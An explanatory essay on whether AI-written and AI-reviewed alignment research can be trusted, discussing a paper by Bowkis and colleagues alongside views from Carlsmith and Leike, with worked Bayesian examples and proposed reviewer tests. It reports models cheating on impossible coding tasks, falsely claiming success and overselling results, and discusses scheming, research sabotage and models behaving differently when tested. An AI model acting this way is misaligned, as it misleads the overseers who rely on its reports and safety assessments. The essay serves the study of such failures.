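Anthropic chose its ten alignment failures partly because researchers could measure whether a fix worked with a benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgment. Developers can't directly test whether a new model will behave well once it has the power to do serious harm, because they would have to give it that power and risk the disaster they want to avoid. Researchers have to infer the answer from safer tests. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that AI systems could get this inference badly wrong without anyone noticing, even if none of the systems is trying to deceive anyone.

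### How honest research could mislead

The overall safety assessment has to conclude, correctly, that the risk of scheming is low. Researchers can't observe the behaviour that matters, so they use proxies. They give a model a reason to lie and count its lies, or look for signs of deception in its internal activity. They also train models to have a known fault and test whether a method can find it. Someone then has to judge how far each result applies to a more capable model in untested situations.

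Bowkis and colleagues explain why this judgment is difficult using a distinction from Jan Leike's blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on it, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks have no such criteria. Some are still easy to supervise. For example, few people could define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can recognize one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if people's judgment of the results is also systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues put three parts of alignment research in this hard-to-supervise group: judging how well a stand-in represents real safety, combining results that may share the same mistakes, and deciding which research to pursue.

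Even research that produces a clear, measurable result involves judgement calls. An agent that probes a model for misconduct has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create, and which responses count as misconduct. These choices affect how much the experiment can show, but a reviewer may see only the final score.

An AI system that learns such tasks from human ratings will learn people's mistakes along with their good judgment, so its errors will tend to be ones that people don't see. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that current models already oversell results, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed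 success 29% of the time. The testers could catch these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, which they wouldn't know about a real research question.

Human papers contain errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those in AI-written papers to be harder to spot. Training AI systems to win reviewers' approval favours errors that reviewers miss, as in the earlier examples of repeated review. AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. A reviewer who notices a file named `scheming_test.py` will see that it could reveal to a model that it is being tested. The wording of the questions could also reveal this in ways that are harder to spot, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues. An AI system might also rely on arguments that people can't follow, or produce so many papers that people check them in a hurry. If it also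 invents the measures that other agents try to score well on, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that uses it.

These are reasons to expect a problem, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure it. They do not compare the errors in human-written and AI-written alignment papers, and they conclude only that AI-written research could contain more errors after human review.

The last premise is that an alignment error might not be corrected in time, because a developer could deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake. Science often recovers from bad judgment, but recovery can take years. Physicists long believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The premise depends on the first serious failure being too harmful to learn from, so it is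 much stronger for future models than for current ones, whose developers can usually find misbehaviour after release and correct it in the next version.

All of this assumes honest AI researchers; one that wanted to sabotage the work would make checking harder still.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Combining evidence can be misleading when all of it depends on the same assumption. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI system writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Together the papers seem to make scheming very unlikely, but they all assume the same theory of how models behave, such as the persona selection model, which holds that training mainly brings out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers may be unsound.

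Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, so we use hypothetical ones. Suppose that, before considering the papers, there is a 20% chance that the new model schemes. Each paper reports a test that the model passed. A model that doesn't scheme always passes. A scheming model passes half the time if the test's assumption is true, and every time if it is false. Each paper correctly states a 10% chance that its assumption is false.

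Let c be the chance that a scheming model would pass all the tests. By Bayes' rule, the remaining risk is

risk of scheming = 0.2 × c / (0.2 × c + 0.8)

For a single test, c is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.55. If the ten papers depend on ten unrelated assumptions, c is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025, and the risk falls to 0.06%. If they all share one assumption, c is 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.101, and the risk is 2.5%, about forty times as high.

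| Papers | Risk if assumptions are unrelated | Risk if all share one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00016% | 2.4% |

When papers share an assumption, more papers of the same kind hardly help, because the risk can't fall below 2.4%. Testing the assumption itself would be far more useful. If a new study reduced the doubt about it from 10% to 1%, the risk after ten papers would fall to about 0.27%.

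Each of the ten papers is sound and reports its evidence and uncertainty fairly, so a reviewer that read them one at a time would be right to pass them all. The error appears only when somebody multiplies the results together. An AI reviewer could therefore judge every paper correctly and still let through a badly overconfident safety assessment.

To prevent this, the reviewer would have to find what the papers have in common. That is easy if two papers name the same technique, but much harder if they share an assumption that neither states. Comparing papers in pairs isn't always enough. Suppose three tests each have a 50% chance of being invalid. The first two are independent, and the third is invalid exactly when the first two are both valid or both invalid. Any two of the tests are then independent, but the chance that all three are invalid is 25%, not the 12.5% expected if all three were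 independent.

The connections can also change. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, might help. A network makes the calculation easier, but it includes only the connections that somebody has thought of.

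Selecting a few key papers would leave fewer connections to consider, but the assessment would then depend on who chose the papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a variation in which one agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies, and a second agent tries to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. If it succeeded, people would have a faithful condensed version that they could examine more closely, but the original conclusions could still be wrong.

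One critic in the online discussion of the paper thinks it exaggerates the danger of overconfidence. The critic argues that people who know AI-written research is unreliable will give it less weight, so a million such papers might move them only as much as a few thousand written by humans, and the main harm would be wasted effort. Our example partly supports this. A reader who gave each paper a 50% chance of resting on a false assumption, instead of 10%, and treated those chances as unrelated, would estimate the risk at 1.4% after ten papers, not far below the correct 2.5%. After twenty papers, though, the estimate would be 0.08%, when the correct figure is 2.4%. Distrusting each paper separately only delays the mistake, and to avoid it the reader would have to limit how much the whole body of work can count.

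### Would a good record in other fields carry over?

One argument for trusting AI-checked alignment research anyway is that AI reviewers catch errors in other fields, and alignment papers are much like papers in those fields, so the reviewers should catch errors in alignment papers too.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that companies have strong commercial reasons to automate research in biology, physics and computer science, which will require them to learn how to evaluate AI systems' work. If they succeed, similar methods should help with alignment research that resembles work in those fields. Carlsmith also warns that this success could come too late, after AI systems have already sped up the development of more dangerous models.

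The first step of the simple argument is true of some errors. The best AI reviewers find most of the changed numbers and broken equations in papers. But there is much less evidence that AI reviewers find design flaws, and the tests mostly use errors that researchers planted.

Whether alignment papers are similar enough depends on which ones we consider. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is research where a single number goes up or down. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people have to interpret experiments, but they can test an interpretation with more experiments or check it mathematically. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor mathematics can check a claim when people need the answer, so they have to rely on thinking and argument. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are the clearest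 examples. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

Alignment research includes experiments, safety assessments and conceptual questions. An experiment on whether training reduces lying resembles the papers that AI reviewers have already been tested on, but a safety assessment differs because its central claim is about a system that people haven't yet used in the conditions that matter. Carlsmith notes that people have a weak record of reaching agreement on conceptual questions, so their judgments would be a poor guide for training an AI reviewer.

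The similarity also has to be in the features that affect a reviewer's accuracy. The replication forecasters became less accurate when they moved to health behaviour, which is much closer to social science than alignment is. The organisers could discover this because they had the outcomes of 41 replications. Alignment research has no comparable set of known outcomes for scoring a reviewer on claims about the safety of highly capable models.

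An overseer can't work out how common unsound claims are without knowing the AI reviewer's detection rate on alignment papers. Suppose the reviewer flags 300 of 1,000 alignment papers, and we somehow know that its false-alarm rate is 10%. If it detects 70% of unsound papers, as it might with injected errors, about 333 of the papers are unsound. If it detects only 35%, 800 are.

| Detection rate | Unsound papers | Unsound papers that pass | Passed papers that are unsound |
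|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 333 | 100 | 14% |
| 35% | 800 | 520 | 74% |

In both cases, the overseer sees the same 300 flags and 700 papers that passed, so they cannot tell from those totals which case is real.

The consequences of missing an error differ too. Carlsmith points out that a developer can usually try again after a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but perhaps not after a flawed safety assessment. Suppose deploying a safe model does 1 unit of good and deploying a scheming one does 1,000 units of harm. Deployment is then worthwhile only if the risk of scheming is below about 0.1%. In the example of the ten papers, an assessor who treated the assumptions as unrelated would put the risk at 0.06% and recommend deployment. The correct figure is 2.5%, about 25 times the threshold.

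Standards that strict are also very hard to verify. In the earlier example, finding no unsound papers in a check of 60 that had passed only put the share of unsound ones below about 5%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, specialists would have to check about 3,000 papers and find none unsound. An assessment needn't depend on any one paper, so its evidence may not have to meet that standard. But a developer who relies on several papers being independent would also need evidence that they are.

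### How much of alignment research is ordinary science

These objections are weaker for research that people can test in the usual ways, which includes a lot of alignment research. Carlsmith's example is a study in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then behaved badly in unrelated situations. Other researchers can repeat the training, change the data and see whether the explanation still fits. Carlsmith considers this kind of work unusually easy to investigate because researchers can inspect a model's internal workings and run experiments at computer speed, neither of which a biologist can do.

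Leike (2026), who works on alignment at Anthropic, is also fairly optimistic in *Alignment is not solved*. Leike accepts that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task and that Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025. But Leike argues that researchers already have measures for many parts of the work, including how well a strong model learns from a weak teacher and how often an auditing agent can provoke misconduct, and that decisions requiring taste take up only a small fraction of researchers' time.

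Leike also argues that people only need an AI researcher about as good as themselves that they can trust to work on the harder problem of aligning a superhuman system. Human researchers should be able to read and understand what the AI researcher does, since alignment research is their own field.

A reader of Leike's essay objected that researchers can calculate how much of the gap a student model recovers, but that this number may not capture the difficulty of supervising a system smarter than its supervisors. *Benchmarking real work* argues that tasks that are easy to score also make good training material, so results on them overstate how well models do in general. Models' success on scored alignment problems is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do on unscored ones.

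Ordinary experiments can also have conceptual flaws. In the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one commenter described finding two figures for how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would probably confirm both. The commenter suggested that one experiment had measured how quickly the neurotransmitters left the gap between cells rather than how quickly cells reabsorbed them. Carlsmith replied that biologists can test this explanation once someone suggests it, so the question still belongs to normal science.

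Both points seem right, but they apply to different tasks. Experiments can show whether the explanation is correct, but a reviewer has to think of it first, as with the honesty benchmark that actually measured knowledge.

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, objected to Leike's essay on similar grounds. He argued that researchers make fuzzy judgments throughout the research process, so people can't separate those judgments from the crisp work and check only the judgments. He also argued that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field that relied on one model, or a few related ones, would lose some of that protection. Leike replied that most fuzzy judgments don't matter much, and that people would keep checking the important results for some time and could correct shared errors as they found them.

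Leike is probably right about most individual judgments. But a small choice can become important if a model makes it in every project. An AI judge that slightly favors long answers may barely affect one study. If agents use it in all their studies, that bias becomes a shared assumption, like the one in the example of the ten papers. Human reviewers would help most by looking for choices that recur across projects, as well as examining the most striking results.

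Part of the safety assessment may also be easier to supervise than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Another critic in the discussion of their paper, who tests physical AI systems, points out that engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them the tests cover and add new ones as they discover them. That turns one large judgment into many smaller checks. The critic accepts that this wouldn't help much if a model detected the tests and behaved differently as a result. It also wouldn't solve the problem of combining correlated evidence.

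### When human review is the alternative

Human reviewers have many of the same weaknesses, so it would be unfair to reject AI reviewers for being imperfect. Bowkis and colleagues agree that people make systematic errors on hard-to-supervise tasks. Carlsmith adds that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, which makes it unclear whose judgment an AI reviewer should match.

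People reviewing a colleague's work usually have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to find the right answer, not just to produce something that would pass. Carlsmith calls this kind of evidence process-focused, because it concerns how someone produced the work. Reviewers may have less of it for AI authors, so they have to rely more on the paper itself. Better ways of reading a model's motives from its internal activity could eventually restore some of that evidence.

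Comparing AI reviewers with human reviewers also sets the wrong standard for deployment. Suppose human reviewers miss 40% of the serious flaws in safety assessments, and AI reviewers miss 30%. A developer should use the AI reviewers, but a 30% miss rate might still be far too high to justify deploying the model being assessed. If neither kind of review is good enough, the developer needs stronger evidence or more time.

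### Objections that people can verify

Reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one, which suggests that AI systems could become good reviewers before they become good researchers. It also suggests that people could supervise AI authors who are better researchers than themselves. The Alignment journal describes a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu, who extend this comparison to four tasks, ranked from hardest to easiest: writing a paper, reviewing it, checking the review, and deciding a dispute after both sides have presented their arguments. They think current models can already decide such disputes reliably, and they have tested the idea on a real conference rejection.

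Deciding a dispute works well once somebody has raised the right objection, but it can't expose a flaw that nobody has mentioned. If an AI reviewer points out that a test's file name revealed it was a test, a person can open the code and look. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay noted that a favourable verdict is harder to check. The commenter can usually verify a model's report that a paper lacks an important idea, but can't confirm that nothing is missing when the model reports that the paper looks good.

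Carlsmith doubts that this makes alignment special. An AI system that proposes new model designs may also overlook good ones, and companies will have to find ways to get its best suggestions. But overlooking a better design only means missing a possible improvement, whereas overlooking a flaw lets an unsound claim through. AI reviewers are therefore more useful for finding reasons not to deploy a model than for certifying that it is safe.

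Breaking research into smaller parts could also make favourable verdicts easier to check. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue over a claim until they reach a single point on which the answer depends, and a person judges that point. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some parts will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the next model, and that someone has to combine the answers correctly. In the example of the ten papers, a person could judge every paper correctly and still get the final risk wrong by a factor of forty.

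Despite the first difficulty, the method helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. How often that is true in alignment research is an open question. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained people could evaluate new work in string theory this way, even if they divided it into small tasks and heard AI systems debate it. Alignment specialists judging work at about their own level should do considerably better.

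### Tests on alignment research itself

Testing reviewers on alignment papers could replace some of this argument with evidence. The Alignment journal plans to give its human reviewers an AI report on each paper, but only after they have submitted their own, so that the AI's opinion doesn't anchor theirs. It expects each AI report to cost about $30 and intends to ask reviewers whether the reports add anything useful. Before a paper goes out for review, the journal also plans to have AI systems look for mistakes that editors can easily verify. It considers current models good at finding such mistakes but weaker at judging a long paper as a whole.

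The order of the reports makes it possible to estimate how many flaws the AI reports missed. Asking reviewers whether a report was useful, as the survey at AAAI-26 did, would show only what they thought of it. Suppose that, over a set of papers, the human reviewers find 12 serious flaws and the AI reports find 10, with 6 in common, and that specialists confirm them all. The AI reports found 6 of the 12 flaws that people found, or half. If they also found half of all the flaws, there are 20 in total. People and AI together found 16, so neither found the other 4.

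Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It works only if the two searches are independent, so the human reviewers shouldn't see the AI report first. Even then, if people and AI systems tend to overlook the same flaws, their findings will overlap more than independent ones would, and the estimate of how many flaws remain will be too low. The estimate would also be rough because the journal expects few submissions at first. But it would come from real alignment papers with their authors' own mistakes, and even a minimum number of missed flaws would be useful to know.

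Another proposal, from Bowkis and colleagues, is to use research projects whose outcomes are known but which ended after a model's training cutoff, so that the model can't simply remember the answer. Researchers could give it the notes, code and drafts from partway through a project and see how well it continues the work compared with people. To test a reviewer, they could show it the evidence available before the outcome was known, ask which conclusions were justified, and compare its answers with what later work showed. Unlike a test with injected errors, this would include mistakes that real researchers made and didn't notice at the time.

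They also propose tasks that specialists find easy to judge and other people don't. Non-specialists would judge the work with AI help, and the specialists' answers would show whether the help had worked. Carlsmith suggests similar tests in other subjects. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce a recent result with help from an AI system that hasn't seen it, or people could look for subtle mistakes that researchers had planted in philosophical arguments. Such tests would show whether AI help lets people judge work beyond their own abilities. They couldn't show how far this extends, because at some point no specialist could provide the correct answer.

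None of these tests covers the problem of the ten papers. For that, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents forecast sets of related events. Suppose two candidates from the same party, in neighbouring states, each have a 50% chance of winning. A forecaster who ignored the connection would give a 25% chance that both win, but the true figure might be 40% if the same national mood affects both. Researchers can score many such forecasts once the results are known. A model that did badly would be a poor choice for writing a safety assessment. Good scores would show that a model can handle familiar kinds of connection, but not that it can find an assumption a whole field has overlooked.

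Finished alignment projects are closer to the real task, but there may be few of them, especially for newer models, because fewer projects will have ended since those models were trained. If a reviewer judged 21 of 30 projects correctly, its accuracy would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 83%. Bowkis and colleagues point out that older models could be tested on more projects, but developers would want to know about the newest model. The test would also include only questions that somebody had managed to answer, and the accepted answers from the most recent projects might turn out to be wrong.
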